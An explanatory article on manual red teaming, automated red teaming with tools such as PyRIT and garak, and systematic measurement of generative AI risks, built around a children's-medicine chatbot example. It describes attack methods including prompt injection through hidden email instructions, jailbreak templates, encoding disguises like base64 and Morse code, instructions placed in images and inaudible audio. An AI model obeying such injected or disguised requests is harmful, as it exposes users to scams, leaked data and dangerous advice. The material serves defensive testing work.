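# Manual red teaming, automated red teaming and systematic measurement of AI risks

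## Red teaming, measurement and the three layers

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker, or as a user who could run into harm, to find the system's failures. Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, use it to look for harmful behaviour such as hate speech, leaked private data or dangerous medical advice. In manual red teaming, people write the inputs, read the responses and judge them. In automated red teaming, software varies or generates the inputs and usually scores the responses too. Developers also use systematic measurement, running a defined set of tests under fixed scoring rules to estimate how often a specified failure occurs.

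Manual red teaming, automated red teaming and systematic measurement all consist of sending inputs to an AI system and examining its outputs, but they are used to answer different questions. A reader who mistakes an answer to one question for an answer to another can be badly misled about how safe a system is. Microsoft has set out the division more explicitly than most developers, in guidance that goes back to 2023.

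### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from Cold War simulation exercises run by the US Defense Department. A red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States and its allies, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 article on Microsoft's news site. Some decades ago, cybersecurity specialists borrowed the term for teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The practice is mature in cybersecurity, where testers with hacking skills try to gain unauthorised access to a specific physical or digital target, according to *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET finds the definition "fuzzier" for AI.

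Microsoft's history partly explains the fuzziness. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the company's AI Red Team in 2018 as a traditional red team of cybersecurity experts. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers who studied whether generative systems could harm people, through deliberate misuse or through flaws that training and evaluation had missed. The groups merged into one team that dealt with both data theft and biased output. The combined team added a linguist, a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, among others.

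In 2023 Microsoft published an account of what the team had learned from testing large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Much of it concerns how LLMs differ from ordinary software, including in who can trigger a failure. A conventional security team thinks mostly about malicious adversaries, but a chatbot can produce hateful or dangerous text for someone who did not want it. The team therefore played regular users as well as attackers when it tested the new Bing, Microsoft's search engine with a built-in chatbot.

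Results also vary from run to run. Traditional security testing is generally deterministic, so running the same tool on the same input gives the same result each time. A language model usually draws each piece of its response at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same input can lead to a harmless response on one run and a harmful one on the next. Suppose that a probe (one input or conversation meant to reveal a failure) draws a harmful response with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing at least one harmful response in *K* runs is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If a failure occurs in one run out of a hundred, a tester has a 1 percent chance of catching it in one try and about a 63 percent chance in a hundred tries. A single harmless response is therefore weak evidence that the failure can't happen, although one harmful response is enough to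 show that it can.

Finally, developers keep changing the product. They may swap in a new model or edit the system message, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any user input. Nobody can predict the effect of such an edit without testing, so Microsoft's training text *What is AI red teaming?* treats a changed system message as a reason to repeat red teaming. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also describes red teaming as cyclical, especially when an application's structure changes. Even a thorough test before launch may not apply to the product a month later.

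### One failure, three questions

Suppose a company is building a chatbot that answers parents' questions about common medicines. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, its basic guide for developers, recommends bringing in medical experts for a health-care product, so the testing team includes a pharmacist. She poses as a parent and asks how much of a painkiller to give a feverish toddler, and the chatbot gives the adult dose.

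That is manual red teaming, which is used to find out what can go wrong. Nobody on the team had to suspect this failure in advance. The pharmacist recognised it because she knows the right dose, and one recorded exchange is enough evidence. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". It produces examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for, but does not try to count them.

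An engineer now feeds the pharmacist's question to a tool, which rephrases it, translates it, substitutes other medicines and ages, and sends every version to the chatbot. The team learns that the failure persists in Spanish, affects two further medicines, and disappears when the parent mentions the child's weight. The most direct use of such a tool is to find out how widely a weakness extends once a person has found it. Microsoft's own tool for this kind of work is PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which is free to use and modify. *How to Red Team GenAI*, an article by Microsoft's security staff in the trade publication Dark Reading, presents PyRIT as an aid to human testers and explicitly not as a substitute for them. Some automated methods also look for failures that no person has yet seen, which is closer to what the pharmacist was doing.

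The company still does not know how often parents would receive a dangerous dose. The engineer chose the variants because they were likely to cause trouble, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. For systematic measurement, the team first has to define the failure, perhaps as any stated dose above the limit on the medicine's leaflet for a child of that age. It then assembles questions like those parents actually ask, runs each one several times because responses vary, and applies the same written rule to every response. After the engineers change the system message, the team can run the same set again to see whether the failure rate has fallen.

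Counting failures requires a definition of failure, and the test misses any failure outside that definition. If the chatbot recommends permitted doses of two medicines that a child should never take together, the test scores the response as a pass. Somebody has to discover that failure before anybody can measure it, which is the main reason Microsoft recommends a first round of manual red teaming before measurement begins.

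The third layer, systematic measurement, does not require automation. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* describes both manual and automated measurement and advises developers to start with the manual kind. A test belongs to this layer because of its purpose and the fixed rules that follow from it, so a nurse who reads a fixed set of responses and marks each one by hand against a written rule is measuring.

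### How Microsoft drew the line

Microsoft's 2023 account already outlines all three layers in a passage about run-to-run variation. Microsoft writes that it repeats red teaming in several rounds within one operation, has invested in automation to scale the work, and uses a measurement strategy to quantify the extent of a risk. The Bing launch followed this pattern. Dozens of experts spent hundreds of hours probing the product, and their findings informed both the measurement of those risks and the safeguards Microsoft built before release.

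The planning guide states as a rule that red teaming is "not a replacement for systematic measurement". Microsoft asks teams to repeat this in their reports so that readers do not take specific examples as a measure of how pervasive a harm is. Testers may have needed eleven attempts or several thousand to collect ten harmful responses, and they chose their inputs in the hope of causing a failure. Finding no harmful responses is just as hard to interpret, because the product may be safe or the testing may have been unimaginative.

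By 2024 Microsoft had separate teams for red teaming and measurement. According to Ray, the AI Red Team passes each issue it finds to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how serious a threat the issue poses before other groups work on a remedy. In January 2025 Microsoft still described red teaming as the "first step", followed by work to measure, manage and govern the risk.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) groups the three layers into two activities, red teaming and systematic measurement. The AI Red Team covers the first two layers through "human-led and tool-based adversarial testing", and ran more than 100 operations in 2025. Central teams manage systematic measurement separately, and over the past year they emphasized psychological and social harms, offensive cyber capabilities and ordinary malfunction.

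The boundary between red teaming and measurement is less clear than the 2023 guidance suggests. Microsoft organises the 2026 report by the functions of a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and discusses adversarial testing and systematic measurement together under "Measure". Red teaming also appears under "Map", as one way to identify risks. The training text assigns systematic, automated measurement to the red teams themselves. The team that does each task and the heading the company reports it under have varied, but finding a failure has remained distinct from estimating how often it occurs.

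### Wider uses of the term

Outside Microsoft, many authors apply "red teaming" to all three layers. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, but acknowledges a "lack of clarity" about which approaches belong. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues make a similar complaint about the definition in a US presidential executive order, which leaves open, among other things, which undesirable behaviours testers should look for. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats manual and automated prompting as ways to perform the same step, in which testers try to elicit undesirable behaviour.

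Chouldechova and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, also use "red teaming" broadly, to cover adversarial testing, jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent) and related methods. They observe that people traditionally used red teaming to gather qualitative information and now increasingly use it to produce numbers, most often an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. The 2026 systematic review treats that rate as a standard metric. The usage of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, falls somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* calls the testing of models by other models "automated red teaming" and presents it as a complement to manual work. But the company also describes red teaming as a qualitative approach that can prepare for automated, quantitative evaluation, which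 is close to Microsoft's rule.

Both the broad and narrow uses of "red teaming" are acceptable, but the narrow one is more informative. In the broad sense, a developer that says it has red teamed a model could mean that twelve specialists spent a week on it or that a script replayed an old list of prompts overnight.

### Benchmarks, models and applications

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with fixed scoring, used to compare different systems or versions of the same system. It belongs to the measurement layer. Microsoft's 2026 list of measurement tools includes open-source benchmarks on subjects such as hazardous content and AI companionship. Red teamers instead follow up half-promising responses and drop lines of attack that lead nowhere, which would spoil the comparison if done during a benchmark.

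Automation makes red teaming harder to distinguish from measurement. When one model writes the attacks and another judges the responses, the procedure can look much like a benchmark run, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that such methods "blur the line" between the two. A workable test is whether the inputs and the scoring rule stay the same from one system to the next. If an attack tool adapts its probes to each target (the model or complete application under test), it is still searching for failures. If a team saves those probes and replays them unchanged against every new version, it has built a small benchmark, with the usual weakness that it contains only failures somebody had already found.

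The target matters as much as the method. Microsoft distinguishes testing a base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, from testing an application built on it, such as Bing Chat, and it did both before releasing Bing Chat. Tests on the model come early and reveal its capabilities, its limits and how people could misuse it. Tests on the application also cover everything around the model, including the system message, the filters and the search results that feed into a response. The 2026 report adds a category between the two, platform services, on which developers build and run their own applications.

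The two levels can give opposite results. In the medicine example, the base model might state the adult dose while a filter in the finished chatbot blocks it. Or the model might answer well on its own but give a wrong dose inside the application, because the application has supplied it with the leaflet for a different product. The model's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate that parents would experience. Microsoft advises developers to test the application through its real user interface as far as possible, to test with and without safeguards, and to state in every report which access point the testers used. If the testers did not use the live product, Microsoft suggests considering a later round of tests on it.

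## How people look for failures by hand

Before probing a product, manual red teamers decide which harms matter for it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team makes that decision, drawing on more than 80 operations up to October 2024. The team starts from the damage a failure could do in the real world and works backwards to the ways an attacker or an ordinary user could cause it. In the team's experience, this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from an attack technique.

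Testers choose which harms to look for based on what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may be unable to read base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, so testing whether it obeys harmful requests in base64 would probably waste their time. A larger model that can read base64 does need the test. The same model can also do far more damage when summarising patient records than when helping somebody write a short story.

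### The steps of a manual exercise

Microsoft's planning guide recommends a mixed group of testers. Security specialists know how to extract a hidden system message or bypass a filter, while ordinary users who had no part in building the product can run into problems its developers did not expect. For the medicine chatbot, the group might include the pharmacist, a security tester and several parents. The organisers tell them what the product does, how to access it, how long to test it and how to record what they find. Testers acting as ordinary users may need less time than those acting as attackers.

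In the first round, the testers explore freely and write down anything that looks like a problem. If the organisers asked only for examples of wrong doses, a parent might not report that the chatbot had advised waiting until morning to get help for a seriously ill baby. Open-ended testing is meant to reveal risks the organisers hadn't thought of.

Each record should contain at least the date, the exact input, and either the output or a screenshot of it. If the system gives each exchange an identifier, the tester notes that too, so that an engineer can find the exchange. A shared spreadsheet is often the simplest place to keep these records. Testers can read one another's entries, which gives them ideas and keeps them from reporting the same thing twice.

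The organisers then turn the entries into a list of harms, with definitions and examples. In later rounds the testers probe for the harms on the list, check whether fixes have worked and add any new harms they find. A tester following up the overdose, for example, might notice and add the unsafe combination of medicines that a test of doses would miss. The organisers decide what to pursue next based on how severe each harm is and where it is likely to arise. They may also give testers new assignments between rounds to keep them inventive, although the testers then need time to learn the new task.

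After each round, the organisers send a short report to the people responsible for the product, with the main issues, a link to the raw data and the plan for the next round.

### Describing a finding

Engineers need more than a transcript of a bad response to know what to repair, so Bullwinkel and colleagues break each finding into five parts. The *system* is the model or application under test, and the *actor* is the person the tester imitates. *Tactics and techniques* cover the stages of the attack, the method used at each stage and the steps for repeating the attack. The *weakness* is the flaw that made the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that results.

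Their worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user an email with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to output a malicious link. The actor is the scammer, although the person using the assistant is innocent. The technique is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a model in the material it reads. It works because language models often fail to distinguish the developer's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which could steal data or install malicious software if the user clicks it.

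A weakness and its impact need separate entries because one weakness can cause several kinds of harm. Blocking the malicious link would stop this scam, but the assistant might still follow another hidden instruction, such as one to forward the user's messages to a stranger.

The actor can be an ordinary user with no hostile intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when such a user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, but they find that most safety research assumes an attacker. The table applies the scheme to the email example and to two tests the team ran with harmless users in mind.

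| | Email assistant | Chatbot | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises emails | Chatbot built on a language model | Model that makes images from text |
| Actor | Scammer | User in distress | Average user |
| Technique | Hidden instruction in an email | Role-played conversations over several turns | Prompts that leave people's gender open |
| Weakness | Model confuses instructions with data | Inadequate safety training | Bias in the model |
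| Impact | Stolen data or malicious software | Harm to the user's mental health | Images that may reinforce stereotypes |

The scheme fits security attacks better than the other cases. The team classifies the distressed user's conversation as "defense evasion", a category from catalogues of hostile attacks, although a grieving person who asks a chatbot for advice is not trying to evade anything.

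### A user in distress and a biased image generator

In the chatbot test, team members played roles including someone who had lost a loved one, someone who wanted mental health advice and someone who expressed an intention to self-harm, to see how the model would respond over several turns. The testers had to judge how a vulnerable person might take its replies. A list of forbidden words would be of little use, because a sympathetic sentence can be helpful at one point in a conversation and dangerous at another.

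The team also lacked a settled standard for a good response and was still writing one with colleagues at Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The draft guidelines describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and list the possible harm to the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results for the chatbots, so the case shows how to look for this kind of harm but not how common it is.

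For the image generator, the team wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room, without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand.

The repetition was necessary because a single picture of a male boss is not evidence of bias. If a generator were equally likely to make the boss a man or a woman, 50 images would usually include between 18 and 32 men. A count of 45 would be strong evidence of a skew, while a count of 28 would not. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the images but no totals, so readers can't tell how large the skew was.

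People had to judge what the figures in the images looked like, and somebody also has to decide what would count as fair. One standard is equal numbers of men and women, and another is the actual make-up of the workforce. The same 50 images can meet one standard and fail the other. The test is already close to systematic measurement because it uses fixed prompts and repeated runs.

### Expertise, language and culture

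Judging whether instructions for a laboratory procedure would work takes far more expertise than recognising an insult. Bullwinkel and colleagues find language models adequate for simple judgements, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several operations, their team called in specialists because neither its members nor a model could assess the risk.

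Annotators need expertise even when they have a written rule to follow. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gives the example of an annotator with programming experience, who can judge whether a piece of code would work but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. This problem is likely to grow as models improve, because fewer people will know enough to check the responses.

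Language is a related difficulty. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, although the later stage of training, including safety training, had been only in English. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other three languages better than the team had expected. But all four languages have large amounts of text online, and the team says languages with less text need further study. Translating the probes would not be enough, because what counts as harmful differs between political and cultural settings.

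### Anthropic's crowd of 324

In an early large study, Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, people who do short paid tasks online, rather than choosing specialists. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that they produced 38,961 attacks. Their pay alone came to at least $60,000.

Each worker held a conversation with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. The instructions suggested topics but let the worker choose, and they did not define "harmful". After every message, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message to catch a failure, and Anthropic used the pairs to train a model to score harmlessness. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

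The workers did not know which model they were attacking. Anthropic used models of three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with four levels of protection, including none. According to the harmlessness scores, larger models were harder to attack when they were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. Models with the other levels of protection showed no such trend. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size at any level of protection, so the main finding depends on which measure of success one trusts.

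The hardest models to attack were those that generated 16 responses and showed the worker only the two that scored as least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that this was partly because these models tended to give evasive answers, which can score well on harmlessness while being of little use.

The nearly 39,000 attacks were less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers produced some 80 percent of them. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insult about one group after another, and most were paid by the set of conversations, which rewarded speed. Nobody asked for malicious code, even though the models' training data included Python programs. In informal tests, a few Anthropic staff who knew the models well found that they could get harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character. The released data contained no attacks of this type.

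Anthropic published the attacks, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) still lists the data among four widely used red-teaming datasets. Ganguli and colleagues suggested passing specialised subjects to outside organisations, because they could not tell whether a crowdworker was able to judge instructions for making a drug or a bomb. Anthropic later used subject experts to test Claude 2 for national security risks.

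### OpenAI's invited experts

OpenAI has used outside testers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give four reasons: to discover new risks, to test safeguards, to bring in specialist knowledge and to get a more independent assessment. OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test, because they know what a new model can probably do, and the outside experts can then widen or narrow the search.

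The choice of experts depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI's priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

OpenAI also has to decide which version to give the testers. Failures found in an early model without safeguards may be out of date by the time the product is finished. The released product has the real safeguards, including user monitoring, but by then the public is already exposed to any failure the testers find. Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing the version to suit the aim of the exercise.

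Testers of DALL-E 2 got around a block on sexual images by describing things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release. Testers also found that GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes began to imitate the user's voice.

After the testing, OpenAI's staff check each example against the company's policies. If no policy covers it, they have to decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave, so the testing can change what counts as a failure. OpenAI also reuses the testers' prompts in repeatable tests.

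Inviting outsiders also carries risks. A tester who discovers a new jailbreak has information that could help an attacker, and researchers with early access may gain an unfair advantage over competitors. The process may also be too expensive for smaller organisations to copy.

### The strain on testers

Manual red teaming exposes people to material most would rather avoid. Ganguli and colleagues consulted professionals who protect content moderators and borrowed several of their methods, including warning workers about the content in advance and letting them avoid any subject they found upsetting. A separate group reviewed the finished conversations and could skip any of them after seeing a preview. Anthropic paid these reviewers at least $20 an hour and gave them a shared chat channel for support.

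The reviewers also rated their feelings in a survey, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive", and several reviewers said they enjoyed the work. These results are encouraging but weak. They come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and anyone who had stopped because the work was distressing would be less likely to have responded.

*SAGE* (2025), a paper on automated safety testing, describes an unfairness in who is exposed to harmful content. People from historically marginalised communities are often the best at recognising content that harms those communities, so organisers have good reason to recruit them, but the work then exposes them to more of it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Microsoft's team adds that testers must be able to stop when they need to. Automation can reduce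 how much disturbing material people have to read, although somebody still has to judge the difficult cases.

### How far people disagree about harm

Even when people read the same conversation, they often disagree about whether the attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks on the same scale as the original worker. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

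κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The four raters reached 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the original worker raised the second figure to 0.55. If raters call 35 percent of attacks successful, which is about the share in the workers' own ratings, two raters would agree 55 percent of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agreed about 77 percent of the time.

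Agreement can be much higher. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 experienced red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half with text alone and half with text and an image. Four models responded to the prompts, and 17 trained annotators rated the 2,904 responses without knowing which model had written each one. They used a five-point scale with a short description of each point, from no harm to severe and possibly irreversible harm. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 1 is also perfect agreement, was about 0.80.

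The written scale and the training may explain much of the difference, but the tasks differed. Van Doren and Ford's annotators judged the harm in single responses, while Anthropic's reviewers judged whether a whole conversation counted as a successful attack. The two statistics also aren't directly comparable.

High agreement does not show that raters are right, because they can share the same mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that harm ratings moved by 100 points when the same dangerous content was worded differently. The paper attributes this to people reacting to the wording rather than the danger. It suggests giving raters pairs of equivalent prompts to check their consistency, and having experts review a sample to find subjects that ordinary raters know too little about.

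### Whether the exercises are too loose to compare

Critics say manual exercises differ too much in scope, access and reporting for anyone to compare their results. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examines six exercises, including the tests of Bing Chat and GPT-4 and Anthropic's crowdworker study. Crowdworkers and visitors to a public event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers tested for six or seven months. Some experts tested models without safeguards, but most testers did not. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost.

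Loose instructions do not guarantee a wide search either. Crowdworkers who had little time kept returning to subjects where harmful output was easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested.

Practitioners reply that red teamers need freedom to discover failures. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open to encourage creativity, although they admit that a hint about code might have filled the gap in their data and that they do not know how specific instructions should be. Bullwinkel and colleagues want organisations to report their findings in a more standard way, but they warn that individual frameworks are "often overly restrictive" and invite other teams to use only the parts of the paper's scheme they need.

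The right scope also depends on the product. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) points out that a question about explosives may be malicious in a general chatbot and legitimate in an application for a defence organisation. A single list of forbidden answers would make the two systems easier to compare, but the comparison would be misleading. The critics themselves acknowledge that, in all six exercises, open-ended red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

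Both sides are right about different parts of the exercise, because the critics mostly want changes to what is recorded, not to how testers search. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes that every report state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings and what other evaluations the system has had. It also lists questions about the version tested, the make-up of the team and its instructions. A developer could answer all of these without telling the pharmacist what to ask. The list also asks which specific vulnerability the exercise aims to find. That question is harder to reconcile with free exploration, because testers cannot know the answer in an opening round. Under Microsoft's procedure, they could answer it from the second round onwards, once they have a list of harms.

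## Turning one human probe into thousands of tests

A manual round produces a list of harms and the prompts that revealed them, but the testers have usually tried each prompt in only one or two wordings. The pharmacist who got an adult dose from the medicine chatbot asked one question, in English, in the tone of a calm parent. An automated tool can use her question as a seed prompt, which is a probe, usually written by a person, that the tool uses to generate variants.

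Microsoft's red team turned to automation because it had too many products to test by hand, and those products increasingly handled images and sound as well as text. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with moving the team from fully manual probing to probing supported by automation. They say it helped the team find serious weaknesses faster, but give no figures for the time saved.

### One seed prompt in PyRIT

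PyRIT consists of separate parts that a tester can combine, replace or skip. Microsoft compares them to Lego bricks. We can see what each part does by following the pharmacist's question through them.

The tester first adds the question to a *dataset*, a collection of prompts and other attack material such as images and templates. The tester also states an objective, which here is to get the chatbot to recommend a dose above the limit for a toddler. Any test can then use the question as a seed prompt.

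A *template* is a standard text with a gap for the seed, so a tester can use the same template with every seed in the dataset. One template might place the seed question after a description of a parent alone with a sick child at two in the morning. PyRIT's collection also includes jailbreak templates, which surround a request with a story or extra instructions.

A *converter* produces a changed version of the prompt, such as a Spanish translation. Testers can stack converters so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Microsoft's *Converters*, a page of the tool's documentation, demonstrates this with the harmless request "tell me how to cut down a tree". The first converter has a language model rephrase the request as a question about felling a tree, and the second puts dashes between the letters. The order matters because, if it were reversed, the language model would have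 to rephrase a string of letters separated by dashes.

The *target* receives the converted prompt and returns a response. PyRIT can reach the chatbot through a programming interface or operate its web page in a browser, which is closer to how a parent would use it. If neither is possible, PyRIT can print the prompts for a tester to enter by hand. A target can also be something other than a model, such as a storage account. In a prompt injection test, PyRIT may first send a document with hidden instructions to the account, then ask an assistant with access to that account to read the document.

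If the chatbot replies in Spanish, another converter can translate the reply into English before anyone judges it.

The *judge*, which PyRIT calls a scorer, returns a verdict on the response, which can be true or false, a category or a point on a scale. The judge can be a language model, a content filter or a rule the team has written. For the medicine chatbot, a rule could compare the stated dose with the limit on the leaflet. Without a judge, PyRIT marks the result "undetermined".

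PyRIT stores the original prompt, the converted prompt, the response and the score in a database called *memory*, which also supplies the earlier messages in longer conversations. *PyRIT Assess*, a consultancy's review of the tool, recommends keeping these records in an isolated environment with restricted access because they include harmful prompts and responses, and possibly leaked data.

The *attack*, called an orchestrator in older versions of PyRIT, joins these parts. It takes the objective, runs the seed through the converters, sends the result to the target, passes the response to the judge and returns the outcome. The simplest attack sends only one prompt. Others continue for several turns, and some use an attacker model to write each new message.

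### What converters change

In May 2026 PyRIT had 82 converters, 63 of which turned text into other text. Microsoft groups the converters mainly by medium, such as text, audio, images and files, but grouping them by what they test makes the results easier to interpret.

| What changes | Examples in PyRIT | What a new failure may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rephrasing, past tense | The safeguard depends on how the user phrases the request |
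| Language | Translation, Arabic in Latin letters | Safety training or filters cover the language poorly |
| Encoding | Base64, Morse code, look-alike letters | The model can decode text that the safeguards do not recognise |
| Tone | A different mood, persuasive appeals | The response depends on how the user sounds |
| Medium | Speech, PDF, text in an image, QR code | Safeguards for typed text do not cover other inputs |

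The most useful group of variations depends on the actor the team has in mind. An ordinary parent asking about a child's fever may write in Spanish, leave out the child's age or sound frightened, but will not use Morse code. An attacker might try Morse code if it gets past a filter.

The audio converters cover both kinds of actor. Some add an echo or white noise to a recording, so that it sounds like a caller in a noisy room. Another raises the frequency by 20,000 hertz, which puts the sound above the range of human hearing. A tester could use it to check whether a voice assistant reacts to inaudible instructions.

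Some converters follow a fixed rule and produce the same output each time. Others use a language model to rewrite the prompt, so their output can differ between runs and needs closer checking. PyRIT also lets testers convert only part of a prompt, or review a converted prompt before it is sent.

### Why a disguised request can succeed

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples, mostly in ordinary language. A request with its letters reversed looks very different from those examples, but a capable model may still decode it and answer a question it would have refused in plain text. A filter that looks for certain words can also miss a harmful request, because it won't find those words in a base64 version of the prompt.

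Microsoft illustrates this with a question about how to rob a bank. The model refuses the direct question but answers when a converter reverses the characters. The example is a diagram in a product guide and doesn't show how often the method works.

In a real test, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model that takes both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when they placed the malicious instructions on an image. A team that had tested only typed requests would have thought the model much safer than it was. The account does not include the number of attempts, so "often" could cover a wide range of rates.

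In Microsoft's operations, simple changes like these often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's internal parameters, and sometimes better. Calculated attacks take a lot of computation and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not allow. The comparison comes from the team's experience, not a controlled experiment, but it is a good reason to try the simple converters first.

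A smaller model may give a harmless response only because it can't decode the prompt, so the response is weak evidence about the model's safeguards. Besides base64, Bullwinkel and colleagues mention ASCII art, in which typed characters form a picture. If the developer later switches to a larger model, the same encoding may succeed, and the earlier results would not have revealed that risk. More capable models can carry other risks too. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

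Testers can check for this problem by encoding a harmless question with a known answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" If the model can't answer it, they should report the results for that encoding separately and not count them as successful refusals.

### Forty ideas and 4,800 responses

Suppose the team has 40 seed prompts, converts each one in 12 different ways and sends every converted prompt to the chatbot 10 times. This produces 40 × 12 = 480 prompts and 480 × 10 = 4,800 responses. In Microsoft's demonstration, translating a short question into French, getting a response and translating the response back took about six seconds. At that speed, 4,800 exchanges would take about eight hours if the tool ran them one after another.

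The repeats deal with run-to-run variation. If a failure occurs one time in ten, ten tries have about a 65 percent chance of catching it. The conversions show whether the failure depends on the form of the request. It makes sense for one of the 12 conversions to leave the seed unchanged, so that the team can tell whether the other 11 made any difference.

Repeats and conversions do not add new subjects, so the 4,800 responses still test only 40 underlying ideas. Doubling the repeats would produce 9,600 responses. Applying every ordered pair of different converters, instead of one converter at a time, would produce 132 versions of each seed and 52,800 responses. Both changes would still test the same 40 ideas. A 41st seed would add only 120 responses, but it might cover a new subject, such as two medicines that a child should never take together.

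The total can also make one weakness look like many. If a single seed, such as a question about one medicine, causes a failure in every version and every repeat, it produces 120 harmful responses, or 2.5 percent of the total. The attack success rate would be the same if each of the 40 seeds produced three harmful responses, but the repairs needed would be very different. The team should report how many seeds caused at least one failure as well as the overall rate, and any margin of error has to allow for related tests failing together.

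### A hosted scan

PyRIT's users have to install it, choose the seeds and converters, and set up a judge. Microsoft also offers the AI Red Teaming Agent, which makes many of these choices for the customer. It is part of Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud platform for building AI applications, and uses PyRIT for its attacks. Microsoft launched it in April 2025, arguing that the time and expertise required for manual red teaming were slowing down many organisations (Microsoft, 2025).

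The customer selects a target, and the agent supplies seed prompts in four categories: hateful and unfair content, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. It can send a seed directly or apply an attack strategy to it first. A model trained to simulate attacks carries them out, and automated evaluators score each pair of attack and response. The agent then produces a score card with attack success rates, which the customer can break down by risk category and technique and compare over time.

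Eighteen of the 24 strategies on Microsoft's list disguise the prompt by changing how its characters are written or encoded, for example with Morse code or accents. One changes the tense, and the others include jailbreaks, hidden instructions and conversations over several turns. None translates the prompt into another language, so a standard scan could miss a failure that occurs only in Spanish, even though PyRIT has a translation converter.

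A scan can also be very small. Microsoft's *Task 01*, a workshop exercise, has participants run 20 attack prompts, five in each category, and check that none succeeded. That is a reasonable way to learn the tool, but a chatbot that failed on one such prompt in ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of passing all 20.

Microsoft describes the agent as a way to identify and evaluate *known* risks. It also acknowledges that the scans represent only adversarial users, so the score card can't show how often ordinary users would encounter a harmful response. The medicine chatbot could get a perfect score card and still recommend an adult dose for a toddler, because none of the four categories covers accidental overdoses.

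### Comparison with garak

NVIDIA maintains a free tool called garak, short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares it to nmap, a program that security specialists use to scan computer networks. Garak runs a collection of probes on a model or dialogue system to look for problems such as jailbreaks, leaked data and misinformation. Some probes are fixed, and others adapt to the target.

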